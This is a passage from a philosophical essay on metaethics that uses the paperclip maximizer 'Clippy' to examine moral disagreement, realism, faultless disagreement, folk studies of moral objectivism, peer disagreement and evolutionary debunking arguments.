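The figures that Dung cites for specialists come from the 2020 PhilPapers survey, in which David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers 100 questions and 1,785 responded. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023) reports the results for all respondents. They too favored moral realism, with 62 percent accepting or leaning toward it and 26 percent accepting or leaning toward anti-realism. Sixty-nine percent supported cognitivism, the view that moral judgments can be true or false, and 21 percent supported non-cognitivism, which includes expressivism. On moral motivation, 41 percent favored internalism and 39 percent favored externalism.

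These figures don't show how many philosophers think that Clippy makes a mistake. Realists can disagree about whether it has any reason to stop, and cognitivists include error theorists, who think it does nothing wrong. On a more detailed question in the survey, 32 percent favored naturalist realism, 27 percent non-naturalism, 21 percent constructivism, 11 percent expressivism and 5 percent error theory. Even these answers don't distinguish constructivists who agree with Street from those who agree with Korsgaard, or ardent realists from other realists.

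The survey results are some evidence for realism, since these philosophers are more likely than most people to know the arguments. But people who already believe in moral facts may be more likely to choose ethics as a career. Carlsmith raises this possibility in *The despair of normative realism bot*, comparing it to an explanation he has heard for the high proportion of theists among philosophers of religion, which is that people prefer to devote their careers to things they think are real. Philosophers may also become more attached to moral facts after studying them for years. A survey of professional philosophers can't show how many of them were realists before they chose the subject.

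## Whether agents with different final goals disagree

Philosophers who argue about whether Clippy makes a mistake clearly disagree with one another, but it is less clear whether Clippy disagrees with anyone. Yudkowsky claims that Clippy and a pencil maximizer "are not disagreeing about anything", though they pursue different goals. Other philosophers think that agents can disagree just by wanting or planning incompatible things, in which case the two maximizers may disagree about almost everything.

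### Two conditions for disagreement

Yudkowsky made this claim in reply to an objection from Chappell. Suppose Bob says that abortion is wrong, meaning roughly that his own standards forbid it, and Sally answers, "No, it isn't." Chappell asked how Sally could be disagreeing with Bob, since she needn't deny that his standards forbid it. Bob and Sally obviously do disagree, so Chappell concluded that Yudkowsky's theory couldn't be about morality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), the same objection is often raised against the view that people who call an act wrong are only reporting their own disapproval. G. E. Moore discussed it in 1912.

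Yudkowsky answers that two people disagree only if they are talking about the same thing and one of them could be wrong about it. Bob can be wrong about what his own standards forbid, so error is possible. Whether he and Sally are talking about the same thing depends on how similar their standards are. Each thinks that most people would agree with them after learning the same facts and hearing the same arguments. At least one of them is wrong about abortion if their standards would in fact give the same answer about it, but if their standards would never give the same answer, both are wrong to think that they disagree.

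So two people could argue about abortion for years without knowing whether they disagree. This may be no stranger than two people arguing for an hour about "John" before discovering that they know different Johns.

Clippy and the pencil maximizer don't meet Yudkowsky's conditions. They agree that a certain factory would make more paperclips with more wire and more pencils with more wood. Neither believes there is a further fact about which of the two is worth making, so neither can be wrong about it.

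Yudkowsky warns against saying the same about other people. He thinks that even a psychopath shares a standard with the rest of us if, once fully informed, he would choose to take a pill that made him care about others. He accepts that some psychopaths might refuse the pill. But he thinks that telling someone the two of you have nothing to argue about is an extreme step, and that people shouldn't take it just because they dislike someone's arguments.

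He also allows that the two maximizers disagree if "disagree" covers agents who have nothing to say to each other. Philosophers who think moral judgments aren't beliefs need a sense of "disagree" that doesn't require conflicting beliefs, and they have proposed at least two.

### Conflicts of desire and conflicts of plan

In 1937 Charles Stevenson, an early defender of the view that moral claims express attitudes, gave the example of two people deciding how to spend the evening. One wants to go to the cinema and the other to the symphony. They may agree about what is showing and what the orchestra is playing, but they can't both get what they want if they go out together. Stevenson called this disagreement in attitude. He thought moral disputes usually involve it and often involve disagreement in belief as well.

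Gibbard, in *Thinking How to Live* (2003), describes disagreement in plan. People make plans for situations they will never be in. A woman reading about an old shipwreck might decide that the thing to do as captain at that moment is to stay with the ship. The captain decided to leave, so she disagrees with him, although he died long ago and she can't want anything from him now.

These two accounts give different results in some cases. Suppose first that Clippy and the pencil maximizer want the same ton of steel, Clippy for paperclips and the pencil maximizer for the metal bands that hold erasers. They have the same beliefs about the steel, but only one of them can have it, so they disagree in attitude.

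Whether they disagree in plan depends on what each plans to do in the other's position. If Clippy planned for being the pencil maximizer, it would presumably plan to make paperclips there too, because it bases all its plans on its present goal. The pencil maximizer plans to make pencils there, so their plans would conflict. However, Clippy has little reason to make such a plan, because it will never be the pencil maximizer and a plan it can never use won't lead to any paperclips. Humans make plans like this all the time when they judge other people's choices, and Gibbard thinks this benefits us by helping us work out together how to live.

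Now suppose that the maximizers are in galaxies so far apart that neither can ever affect the other, so they will never compete for steel. Clippy wants there to be as many paperclips as possible anywhere, so it would prefer the distant galaxy to be full of paperclips, while the pencil maximizer prefers it to be full of pencils. These desires can't both be satisfied, though they could be if each maximizer cared only about its own galaxy. Whether their desires conflict therefore depends on what they want, not on whether they ever meet. Disagreement in belief doesn't require contact either. Cohnitz and Marques (2013), in *Disagreements*, point out that two people can disagree without exchanging a word, even if one of them is dead.

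Finally, suppose two runners each want to win the same race. They can't both win, but it seems wrong to say that they disagree. They may have the same opinions about everything, including that each of them should try to win. Stevenson also required that at least one party have a motive for changing the other's attitude, but the runners meet this requirement too, because each would have an easier race if her rival stopped caring about winning. Gibbard's account does better, because each runner can plan to try to win both if she is herself and if she is her rival. Their plans for any given position are then the same.

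| Case | Do their beliefs conflict? | Do their desires conflict? | Do their plans for the same position conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maximizers want the same steel | No | Yes | Yes, if they plan for being each other |
| The maximizers never meet | No | Yes, if each cares about the whole universe | Yes, if they plan for being each other |
| Two runners each want to win | No | Yes | No |

The runners show that a conflict of desires isn't enough for what we ordinarily call disagreement. Conflicting plans seem closer to it, but Clippy probably doesn't make the kind of plan Gibbard has in mind. So Yudkowsky's claim about the two maximizers is plausible even if he is wrong that all disagreement is about some shared subject. The same claim about two people would be less plausible, since people do have opinions about what to do in each other's place.

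### Moral Twin Earth

In *The Language of Morals* (1952), R. M. Hare argued that people can disagree morally even if they apply their moral words to completely different things. He imagined a missionary who arrives on an island of cannibals and learns which of their words means "good". The missionary uses "good" for people who are meek and gentle, while the cannibals use their word for people who are bold and collect a lot of scalps. If each word just referred to the qualities its users apply it to, the missionary and the cannibals would be talking about different things and could both be right. Hare thought they clearly disagree, because both use the word to commend people.

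A moral realist can reply that the missionary and the cannibals may be referring to the same property, and that at least one side is making many mistakes about it. The realist Richard Boyd, for example, holds that a moral word refers to whatever property causally regulates our use of it, which is roughly the property that tends to lead us, over time, to apply the word to things that have it. Boyd thinks "good" works much like "water", which people used for H2O long before they knew any chemistry, and sometimes applied to other clear liquids by mistake.

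In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a case against this theory. They imagine a planet called Moral Twin Earth, whose inhabitants use "right" and "wrong" just as we do when they make decisions, and who are usually motivated to do what they call right. But different properties regulate the two groups' use of the words. On Earth, it is the property of producing the most happiness. On Moral Twin Earth, it is the property of complying with certain duties. Suppose that breaking a promise would make people slightly happier overall. We say that it is right to break it, and the twins say that it isn't. The argument is then:

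1. If Boyd's theory is true, "right" refers to one property when we use it and to a different one when the twins do.
2. If so, we and the twins can both be speaking truly, and our beliefs about the promise don't conflict.
3. But we and the twins seem to disagree about whether it is right to break the promise.
4. So Boyd's theory seems to be mistaken about what "right" means.

The name comes from an earlier example by Hilary Putnam, in which the lakes of a distant planet contain a liquid that looks like water but has a different chemical composition. If its inhabitants called this liquid "water", we would conclude that they meant something different by the word, and nobody would think there was anything left to argue about. It is much harder to draw the same conclusions about the twins' use of "right".

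Yudkowsky's theory has the same problem, because he also thinks that our word "right" refers to a fixed standard and that other species may have different standards. He would have to say that we and the twins don't disagree, as he says about us and the Pebblesorters. But someone who rejects that conclusion about the twins could still accept what he says about the two maximizers. The twins seem to disagree with us because they use "right" to make decisions, give advice and criticize one another. Clippy, as writers on alignment usually describe it, doesn't use any word in this way.

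### Replies to Moral Twin Earth

Some realists look for another theory of reference, on which our word and the twins' word refer to the same property. They might say that a word's role in people's decisions determines what it refers to, so any two words with the role of "right" must refer to the same thing. Or they might say that some properties are naturally easier to refer to than others, and that both words refer to the same one of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a theory should ideally work for other words too, such as "water" and "gold". A theory that gives the desired result for "right" alone is easy to invent, so getting that result is little reason to believe the theory.

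Other realists accept that the two words refer to different properties and explain the appearance of disagreement in another way. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit point out that realists can agree that moral beliefs usually come with desires. We want people to break the promise and the twins want them to keep it, so we disagree in attitude even if our beliefs are compatible. This explanation is consistent with realism, but it would work just as well if realism were false. If it explains why people argue about what is right, the fact that they argue is no longer much evidence for the realist's view that they have conflicting beliefs.

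David Plunkett and Tim Sundell (2013) suggest that people who mean different things by a word may be negotiating how to use it. In one of their examples, two people argue about whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete. Both know how fast he ran and that he was a horse. They may still care about the answer, perhaps because they are choosing the greatest athletes of the century and only one of them wants a horse on the list.

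This differs from a merely verbal dispute. In an example from William James, which Cohnitz and Marques discuss, a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. Campers argue about whether the man goes around the squirrel. He does if "going around" it means being to the north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once the campers distinguish these meanings, they have nothing left to argue about. But distinguishing two meanings of "athlete" wouldn't settle whether Secretariat should be on the list.

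We and the twins might similarly be arguing about which property "right" should refer to, given that everyone will use the word to guide their decisions. But the twins may use "should" differently too, in which case realists face the same problem again. Plunkett and Sundell's suggestion avoids this if the negotiation is just a conflict between what we want and what the twins want, but then it doesn't help show that our beliefs conflict.

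Their suggestion also leaves the two maximizers with nothing to disagree about. Clippy doesn't care what anyone calls "right" unless it affects the number of paperclips. If it did argue with the pencil maximizer about the word, it would do so only to get more paperclips.

### Disagreement without a mistake

If the maximizers do disagree, it seems that they can do so without either of them making a mistake. Something similar may happen when people have different tastes. Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement*, gives the example of Olivia, who thinks that Matisse is better than Picasso, and Felicity, who thinks that he isn't. Both know the work of both artists well and have thought about it carefully. Many people would say that Olivia and Felicity disagree, but that neither is wrong. However, there is a simple argument that this is impossible:

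1. Olivia believes that Matisse is better, and Felicity believes that he isn't.
2. If he is better, what Felicity believes isn't true.
3. If he isn't better, what Olivia believes isn't true.
4. It is a mistake to believe something that isn't true.
5. So one of them has made a mistake.

A realist about art can accept the conclusion and say that one of them is wrong, though we may never know which. As Kölbel points out, this doesn't explain why we treat the question so differently from a question about how many people are in a room. If two people count and get different numbers, they assume that someone has miscounted and count again. They don't usually react like this when they disagree about whether sardines are tasty.

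A more moderate realist might say that Olivia and Felicity have both reasoned perfectly, but that one of them has still reached a false conclusion. Kölbel finds this puzzling, because it is hard to see how Felicity could have arrived at a falsehood if she has all the relevant evidence and has handled it flawlessly. She should at least have been less confident.

Another option is to reject the first step. Perhaps Olivia only believes that she prefers Matisse, and Felicity only believes that she, Felicity, doesn't. Both beliefs can then be true, which explains why neither person is mistaken, but it also means that they don't disagree. Similarly, if one person says that Sara is short, meaning short for a volleyball player, and another says that she isn't short, meaning short for a Brazilian, they aren't disagreeing about Sara.

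Kölbel himself favors a form of relativism that rejects the fourth step. He thinks that a single claim, such as that Matisse is better, can be true from Olivia's perspective and false from Felicity's, and that believing a claim is a mistake only if the claim isn't true from your own perspective. Olivia and Felicity can then have conflicting beliefs about the same claim without either being mistaken. But this makes it unclear why they should bother to argue. If Olivia knows that Felicity's belief is true from Felicity's perspective, and therefore not a mistake, she has no obvious reason to try to change Felicity's mind. Marques objects that a similar view of John MacFarlane's makes disagreements pointless.

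In *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), MacFarlane also separates attitudes that can't both be accurate from attitudes that can't both be satisfied, a distinction that is useful even to people who reject his relativism. If one person believes that a box holds nine paperclips and another believes that it holds ten, their beliefs can't both be accurate. If two people each want to eat the last slice of cake, their desires can't both be satisfied, but neither desire is inaccurate. Clippy's and the pencil maximizer's beliefs can all be accurate, while their goals can't both be fully satisfied. So if one person says that the maximizers disagree and another says that they don't, the two people may just be using "disagree" for different things, as James's campers did with "go around".

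Torfinn Huvenes uses conflicts between desires or preferences to defend faultless disagreement without relativism about truth. On his view, Olivia and Felicity disagree because one favors Matisse and the other doesn't, and neither preference is a false belief. If he is right, the argument above shows only that conflicting beliefs can't both be true, and the maximizers would be an extreme example of disagreement in preference. But if a conflict of preferences is enough for disagreement, Huvenes needs a way to avoid saying that the two runners disagree.

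Whether people can disagree faultlessly about morality is more controversial. Pop (2013), in *Making Sense of Faultless Disagreement*, limits faultless disagreement to judgments that depend on a person's own sensibilities. She thinks these may include some moral judgments, such as how to balance one person's freedom against the protection of others, but finds it much less plausible that someone who approves of torturing people for fun has made no mistake. Following Gibbard, she treats the judgments that allow faultless disagreement as plans, and argues that people discuss them because they want a shared plan for how to live. If Sally accepted Bob's view of abortion while keeping her own, she would have two plans she couldn't carry out together. This gives Bob and Sally a reason to argue even if neither has a false belief. Clippy and the pencil maximizer don't want to live together in any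 particular way, though they may want a shared plan for dividing the steel.

### What people think about moral disagreement

Moral realists often claim that most people think moral questions have correct answers. To test this, psychologists have asked people whether someone must be wrong when two people disagree about morality. Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, first gave 50 Princeton students 26 statements about facts, ethics, social conventions and taste. The students said how strongly they agreed with each statement and whether it was true, false or just an opinion. For each student, the researchers then picked five statements the student felt strongly about and said that someone else had disagreed with the student about them. The student could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, that perhaps neither of them was mistaken, or that the student might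 be mistaken.

Goodwin and Darley combined the two sets of answers into a score from 1 to 3. A student got a 3 for saying that a statement was true or false and that someone was mistaken, and a 1 for saying that it was an opinion and that perhaps nobody was mistaken. The average scores were 2.91 for facts, 2.56 for ethics, 2.00 for conventions and 1.34 for taste. Half of the answers about ethics got a 3. In a second experiment, with 76 students, the researchers asked whether there could be a correct answer instead of whether the statement was an opinion, and 70 percent of the answers about ethics got a 3.

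The students treated some ethical questions very differently from others. In the first experiment, 61 percent said it was true that robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is bad. Only 2 percent said it was true that abortion is permissible in the circumstances described, even though the students, on average, slightly agreed that it is. It is therefore misleading to say these students thought of ethics in general as objective. They also disagreed only with people much like themselves.

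Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, in *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), varied who was disagreeing. They asked 223 students in New York to consider a man who kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive, and another who tests a new knife by stabbing a passerby. One of the student's classmates thinks that the act is wrong, but someone else thinks that it is permissible. Depending on the group, this other person was:

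- Sam, an ordinary student at the same college.
- A Mamilon, a member of an isolated warrior tribe in the Amazon.
- A Pentar, an alien with no interest in love or friendship, whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe.

The students rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that at least one of the two must be wrong. In a later study, 61 students in South Carolina answered the same question about all three.

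| Who thinks the act is permissible | Average rating, separate groups | Average rating, same students |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| A Mamilon | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| A Pentar | 3.2 | 3.7 |

In the later study, the students gave different answers even when they could compare the cases, which suggests that they weren't just being inconsistent. A study of 151 students in Singapore found the same general pattern. Sarkissian and colleagues compare this to how people think about the seasons. Americans may say that January is simply a winter month, until someone reminds them that it is a summer month in Australia.

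The researchers also checked whether students would excuse any mistake by someone from a remote culture. They randomly divided 88 Duke University students into two groups. One group read about a Mamilon who thought that Napoleon had flown into battle in a helicopter and that pasta grows on trees. These students mostly agreed that someone must be wrong, giving an average rating of 5.5. The other group read about a Mamilon who saw nothing wrong with robbing the Red Cross to pay for a holiday, or with breaking a promise to take a sick child to the hospital. They gave an average rating of 3.3.

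These results don't clearly support what Yudkowsky says about maximizers, even though a Pentar is very much like Clippy. Opinions about the Pentar varied widely, and many students must have thought that someone was wrong. The students were also judging only whether the classmate or the Pentar had to be wrong, not whether the two disagreed. Someone who thinks that Olivia and Felicity disagree without fault could say the same about the classmate and the Pentar. And unlike Clippy, the Pentar makes a moral judgment, since it thinks that the killing is permissible.

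### Doubts about the experiments

Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, suspected that the students had imagined the Mamilon and the Pentar misunderstanding what happened. A student might suppose, for example, that the Mamilon thought the stabbing was part of a ritual the victim had agreed to. The Mamilon and the classmate would then be judging different acts, and both could be right even if morality is completely objective. Sousa and colleagues repeated one of the earlier studies with 615 American adults and also asked participants how they thought the Mamilon or the Pentar had understood the act. The answers supported their suspicion. When further studies made it clear that the alien understood the morally important details, most people said that only one side was correct.

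This matters for Clippy because it may understand the stranger's agony perfectly. If the later results are right, most people would probably say that Clippy would be mistaken to call its act permissible. But this wouldn't show that they are moral realists, since expressivists who oppose causing agony can also call Clippy mistaken.

Even the answers about classmates are hard to interpret. Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, point out that a cultural relativist could say that someone who disagrees with her is surely mistaken. If she thinks robbery is wrong because her culture forbids it, she will think a fellow member of that culture is wrong to approve of it. To deal with this problem, *Implicit Metaethical Intuitions* asked about two people from the same culture and then about two people from different cultures, and counted participants as objectivists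 only if they said both times that one person was correct and the other incorrect. Participants could also answer that neither was correct or incorrect, which is closer to what many expressivists have traditionally said.

When Pölzler and Wright asked people to choose among descriptions of theories of morality, about 90 percent of the answers went against objectivism. In Goodwin and Darley's second experiment, 70 percent of the answers were objectivist, but the two figures measure different things. Pölzler and Wright counted the view that morality depends on God's commands as a rejection of objectivism, because it makes right and wrong depend on what someone thinks. Many people who hold that view would say they believe in objective moral truth.

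Most of this research suggests that people don't apply a single theory to every moral question. They are more likely to say that someone must be wrong when they think nearly everyone agrees about the issue. This may be sensible, since widespread agreement is some evidence that a question has one answer for everybody. *Rational learners and metaethics* (2020) reports experiments in which people used consensus in this way. Even participants who denied that a moral claim was true for everyone still regarded very unusual positions as mistaken.

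## Whether another agent's values are evidence about one's own

People who rely on consensus to judge a moral claim treat other people's views as evidence. If agreement can be evidence that a moral view is correct, disagreement can presumably be evidence that it isn't. Yet it would be odd to doubt that suffering is bad just because Clippy doesn't mind it. Whether an agent's values are evidence depends largely on why it has them.

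### Minds that no argument would persuade

Yudkowsky argues in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* that for any argument, however convincing, some possible mind would reject it. He starts with the roughly two to the power of a trillion minds that could be specified in a trillion bits. Any claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. This isn't conclusive, because a claim about a huge number of cases can still be true of all of them, such as the claim that every whole number has a successor.

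Yudkowsky's physical argument is stronger. Suppose a transistor in a mind outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts an argument. Engineers could build a nearly identical mind with a little gray man under the transistor, who climbs out at that moment and sets the output to −3 volts. Nothing in the argument could stop him. He concludes that validity and objectivity can't consist in persuading every possible mind.

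Some readers have taken this to show that there are no moral truths. They seem to assume that if agony really were bad, some argument for this would persuade even Clippy. Other readers have pointed out that by that standard there are no truths in mathematics or science either. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, for example, a tortoise accepts A, and accepts that if A is true then B is true, but won't conclude B. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true then B is true. The tortoise still won't conclude B, and adding more premises never helps.

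Minds can also differ about how to learn from experience. If someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel, a standard rule gives a 5/7 chance that the next ball will be red. Yudkowsky points out that a mind that started with different assumptions about the barrel could arrive at 2/7 while obeying the laws of probability just as strictly. Another mind might reject induction and expect whatever has happened most often to stop happening. If you told it that this method had always failed, it would conclude that the method was about to work. These differences don't make us doubt that there is a fact about the color of the next ball.

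A mind that expects bread to poison it because bread has always nourished it will soon starve, even if it wants to live. Like bad arithmetic, this mistake makes it harder for the mind to get what it wants, whereas wanting to make paperclips doesn't make it harder for Clippy to make them. When people say that science has universally compelling arguments, they may only mean that those arguments would persuade any mind that can function in the world. In that sense, there may be no universally compelling argument against making paperclips.

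This difference doesn't show that there are no moral truths, since a mistake needn't hinder the agent who makes it. But mistakes that do are easier to discover. Two people who disagree about the effects of eating bread can eat some and see what happens, but no similar test would show Clippy that agony is bad. A realist needs another explanation of how we could discover our moral mistakes.

### Possible people who disagree

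A related argument appeals to possible people who reason as well as we do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version that William Tolhurst proposed in 1987:

1. If your belief is justified, nobody could be like you in every way that matters to justification and believe the opposite.
2. For any moral belief you hold, there could be someone who shares all your non-moral beliefs, reasons just as well, and believes the opposite.
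3. That person would be like you in every way that matters to justification.
4. So none of your moral beliefs is justified.

Tolhurst directed this argument at moral beliefs as realists understand them, and he thought it was inconclusive. A realist could reject the third step by claiming that people have a special ability to recognize moral truths, which the other person might lack. She would then have to explain what this ability is.

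Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, gives a reason to doubt that people who disagree about morality could all be faultless. Suppose Joan and John are both intelligent, sober and careful, but get different answers to the same long sum. We conclude that at least one of them made a mistake, because we already think the sum has only one right answer. A realist can similarly infer from a moral disagreement that at least one person has made a mistake, even if she can't yet say where. Anyone who insists that neither person is mistaken is assuming that realism is false.

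If "faultless" just means that both people are consistent, then faultless disagreement is possible in physics too, since someone could hold a crazy but consistent theory of matter. Enoch concludes that the possibility of such disagreement doesn't refute realism. He grants that if two people really do seem faultless, this is some evidence against realism for anyone still undecided about it.

### Moving toward a peer

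*Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism* (Vavova 2014) argues that actual critics can be evidence of a mistake, but merely possible critics aren't, because in their case nobody has looked at the question and reached a different answer. In one of the paper's examples, two friends often split restaurant bills, and when they have disagreed in the past, each has been right equally often. Tonight one works out that they owe $43 each and the other gets $49. Nearly everyone agrees that both should become less confident.

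Conciliationism is the view that you should move toward the opinion of a peer, meaning someone you think is as likely as you are to be right if the two of you disagree. When you decide whether someone is a peer, you must set aside the disputed belief and your reasons for it. Otherwise, if two friends got different answers to a calculation, one could say, "The answer is $43, so you must have made the mistake this time," and anyone could dismiss any number of experts in the same way.

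Suppose Ruth is 80 percent confident that suffering is bad in itself. She then learns that a judge denies it. She thinks the judge is right about such questions 80 percent of the time, and that he reached his view independently of hers. Her new odds are her old odds multiplied by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(judge denies it | suffering is bad) / P(judge denies it | suffering isn't bad)

Her old odds that suffering is bad were 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. The judge had a 0.2 chance of denying that suffering is bad if it is, and a 0.8 chance if it isn't. Her new odds are 4 × 0.2/0.8 = 1, so she should now be 50 percent confident that suffering is bad.

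Now suppose the denial comes from a machine whose makers would have programmed it to deny that suffering is bad whatever the truth was. The machine was certain to deny it either way, so the ratio is 1/1 and Ruth should stay at 80 percent. The table also includes a judge who, for all Ruth knows, is only guessing.

| Who denies that suffering is bad | Chance of denial if it is bad | Chance of denial if it isn't | Ruth's new confidence |
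|---|---|---|---|
| A judge who is right 80 percent of the time | 0.2 | 0.8 | 50% |
| A judge who is equally likely to be that reliable or to be guessing at random | 0.35 | 0.65 | 68% |
| A machine that would deny it whatever the truth was | 1 | 1 | 80% |

Clippy is like the machine in this respect. It only pursues paperclips and doesn't deny that suffering is bad, and its programmers could have given it that goal whether or not suffering was bad. Its intelligence makes no difference, because it never used that intelligence to find out what was worth pursuing. If its programmers had carefully tried to choose the best goal, its goal would be some evidence, but only because it would show what they thought.

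The judge's independence matters as well. If he had agreed with Ruth, her odds would have risen to 16 to 1, or about 94 percent. But if he had copied his opinion from her, his agreement would not have changed her odds.

### How to recognize a peer

It is hard to see how Ruth could know that the judge is so reliable. Vavova illustrates the difficulty with three people who disagree with you about abortion. Ann agrees with you about every other moral question, Beth disagrees about many, and Clarisse, a homicidal sociopath, disagrees about all of them.

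Ann's opinion should trouble you most, because you can assess her by many other moral judgments, and she seems to get those right. With Clarisse, setting aside everything in dispute leaves no moral judgments to assess her by, so you have no good reason to think she is your peer. Vavova says much the same about the ideally coherent Caligula, and doubts that you could ever have good reason to regard someone who denied that pain is bad as a peer about morality. If Vavova is right, Ruth's judge may be impossible to find.

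One might object that Ruth can't dismiss such people unless she has independent reason to think she is more reliable than they are. Vavova answers that this asks too much. Suppose Zelda disagrees with you about everything, including whether grass is green. You then share no beliefs with her that you could use to show you are more reliable. If you had to revise your beliefs whenever this happened, you would have to give up nearly all of them. Vavova therefore thinks disagreement requires you to revise your beliefs only when you have good independent reason to think the other person is at least as reliable as you are.

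This is a good answer to Zelda, but it has the uncomfortable consequence that the most thorough critics are the easiest to ignore. Suppose a slaveholder meets a traveler who rejects slavery, inherited rank and dueling. The more of his society's values she rejects, the less reason he has to consider her a peer. Vavova acknowledges that it can seem narcissistic to carry on as before in such cases, but she replies that conciliationism covers only one kind of evidence, so other requirements of rationality may still apply. The slaveholder might notice that the traveler reasons carefully and knows more than he does about how slaves live. These facts don't depend on her moral views, and they seem to give him some reason to listen.

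Vavova thinks conciliationism leads to doubt about fewer moral questions than people fear. Some apparent moral disputes are really about facts, and philosophers with very different theories often agree about cases. Mill and Kant would both say that you shouldn't kick puppies, Mill because pain is bad and Kant because it might lead you to kick people. When friends who agree about most things disagree about abortion or euthanasia, she thinks they should probably suspend judgment. This result isn't absurd, because these are hard questions on which people are often biased.

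The number of people on each side matters too. If 100 people split evenly over a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, half of them are right, which is no better than they would be expected to do by tossing coins. An even split should therefore make Ruth doubt that she is 80 percent reliable about this question, unless she has independent reason to think she is better than average at such questions. By contrast, nearly everyone thinks that pain is bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that error theorists deny it, but they are a small minority, and the people who disagree with them are just as competent.

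### Whether evolution explains the agreement

Near-universal agreement that pain is bad would be impressive if people had reached it independently. But they may agree because they evolved from the same ancestors. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Street argues that this is a serious problem for realists:

1. Natural selection has strongly influenced what humans value. Ancestors who cared for their children, returned favors and avoided injury tended to leave more descendants.
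2. If there are moral truths independent of our attitudes, this influence either had nothing to do with them or helped our ancestors to grasp them.
3. If it had nothing to do with them, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values were mostly correct. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat.
4. If it helped our ancestors to grasp them, that must be because grasping them was useful. But caring for children leads to more descendants whether or not children are really valuable, so the moral truths add nothing to the explanation.
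5. So a realist must either accept that our values are probably badly mistaken or rely on a poor scientific explanation.

If Street is right, Ruth may be in the same position as the machine. The machine's denial that suffering is bad gave her no reason to become less confident, because the machine would have denied it whether or not it was true. But if natural selection would have made her think that suffering is bad whether or not it is, then her thinking so gave her no reason to be 80 percent confident in the first place.

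Street thinks we should give up realism rather than conclude that suffering isn't bad. If things are valuable because of what we value, it is no coincidence that our values are often correct.

Some realists reply that our values could match the moral truth even if our ancestors never grasped it. Enoch suggested that survival is at least somewhat good. If so, natural selection pushed our ancestors toward valuing something good by pushing them toward valuing whatever helped them survive. This reply assumes a moral claim, but realists can point out that we can't check our eyesight without using our eyes either.

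But other creatures could also use the realist's reply. Darwin suggested that if humans had grown up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. These women could say that the survival of the hive is good, and that natural selection luckily led them to value what promotes it. The reply explains how our values could be correct, but it gives us little reason to think that ours are correct rather than theirs.

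Other realists say that we can reason our way beyond what natural selection gave us. It never favored people for knowing calculus, but some people know it anyway. Perhaps people similarly worked out that they should care about distant strangers, who could never return the favor. Street replies that we can criticize one value only by relying on others, which natural selection also influenced. The comparison with mathematics is also imperfect, because natural selection had some tendency to favor true beliefs about numbers. An ancestor who saw three lions enter a cave and two leave was in danger if he concluded that it was empty. It is harder to explain why natural selection would have favored true beliefs about value.

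A realist can also ask how Street knows that natural selection would have led us away from the moral truth. Without any assumptions about what is good, we can't say whether selection led us toward it or away from it. As with Zelda, we would have set aside everything we could use to judge our own reliability. I think this weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it. Ruth knows nothing about how reliable Zelda is, whereas Street gives her a specific account of where her own values came from, and their truth plays no part in that account.

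Enoch, a non-naturalist, thinks the most serious problem for his form of realism is explaining how our moral beliefs could match the truth. But he points out that the problem would remain even if everyone agreed about everything.

### What we would believe in ideal conditions

In *On What Matters*, Parfit claims that people would largely agree about what matters if they all knew the relevant non-normative facts, used the same normative concepts, understood and carefully considered the arguments, and weren't affected by any distorting influence. This is a claim about what people would believe, whereas Smith claims that all fully rational agents would want the same things. Clippy isn't a counterexample to Parfit's claim, because it needn't use any normative concepts. A Pebblesorter isn't one either, if it uses the concept of what is p-right instead of our concept of what is right.

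Parfit needs to explain why people disagree now. In *Reasons and Persons*, he suggested that people have practiced secular moral reasoning for only a short time, and that it is too early to give up hope of agreement. Enoch emphasizes self-interest, which is rarely at stake to the same degree in mathematics. Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that we ought to give most of our money to famine relief. If they are right, it is easy to see why most people don't believe them, since those who did would have to give up either the money or their good opinion of themselves. Enoch adds that it would be surprising if the American South had opposed slavery and the North had seen nothing wrong with it.

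Some disagreements may be harder to explain in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes research by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett on why certain kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. They attribute the difference to a Southern culture of honor that allows harsh responses to small insults. Many early settlers in the South came from herding communities, where a man with a reputation for violent revenge was less likely to lose his cattle. John Doris and his colleagues think this moral difference might remain even in ideal conditions, because it doesn't seem to depend on ignorance of any fact. But they present this as tentative, and Cohen and Nisbett's evidence doesn't show what Southerners and Northerners would think after long and careful reflection.

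Parfit's claim is hard to test, partly because it is unclear what counts as a distorting influence. If a culture of honor counts simply because it leads people to the wrong conclusions, his claim risks becoming trivial. If only things like ignorance and haste count, the claim is more interesting but also more likely to be false.

Parfit admits that a great deal depends on whether we would agree about morality in ideal conditions. If we would still disagree deeply, he thinks we couldn't reasonably believe that we can recognize moral truths, because each of us would have to suppose that we had this ability and that equally well-placed people lacked it. And if nobody could recognize such truths, he thinks we couldn't reasonably believe that there are any.

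Enoch would resist this, because a realist can say that disagreement, even in conditions that seem ideal, shows that someone has made a mistake, though not who. Joan can be sure that the sum has a right answer, but she should still become much less confident in her own answer when she hears John's. If Ruth's opponents were as well-informed and careful as she was, she would be in Joan's position. So Parfit seems right that such disagreement would undermine our claim to know moral truths, but concluding that there aren't any takes a further step. Enoch agrees that moral truths nobody could know would be little comfort to a realist.

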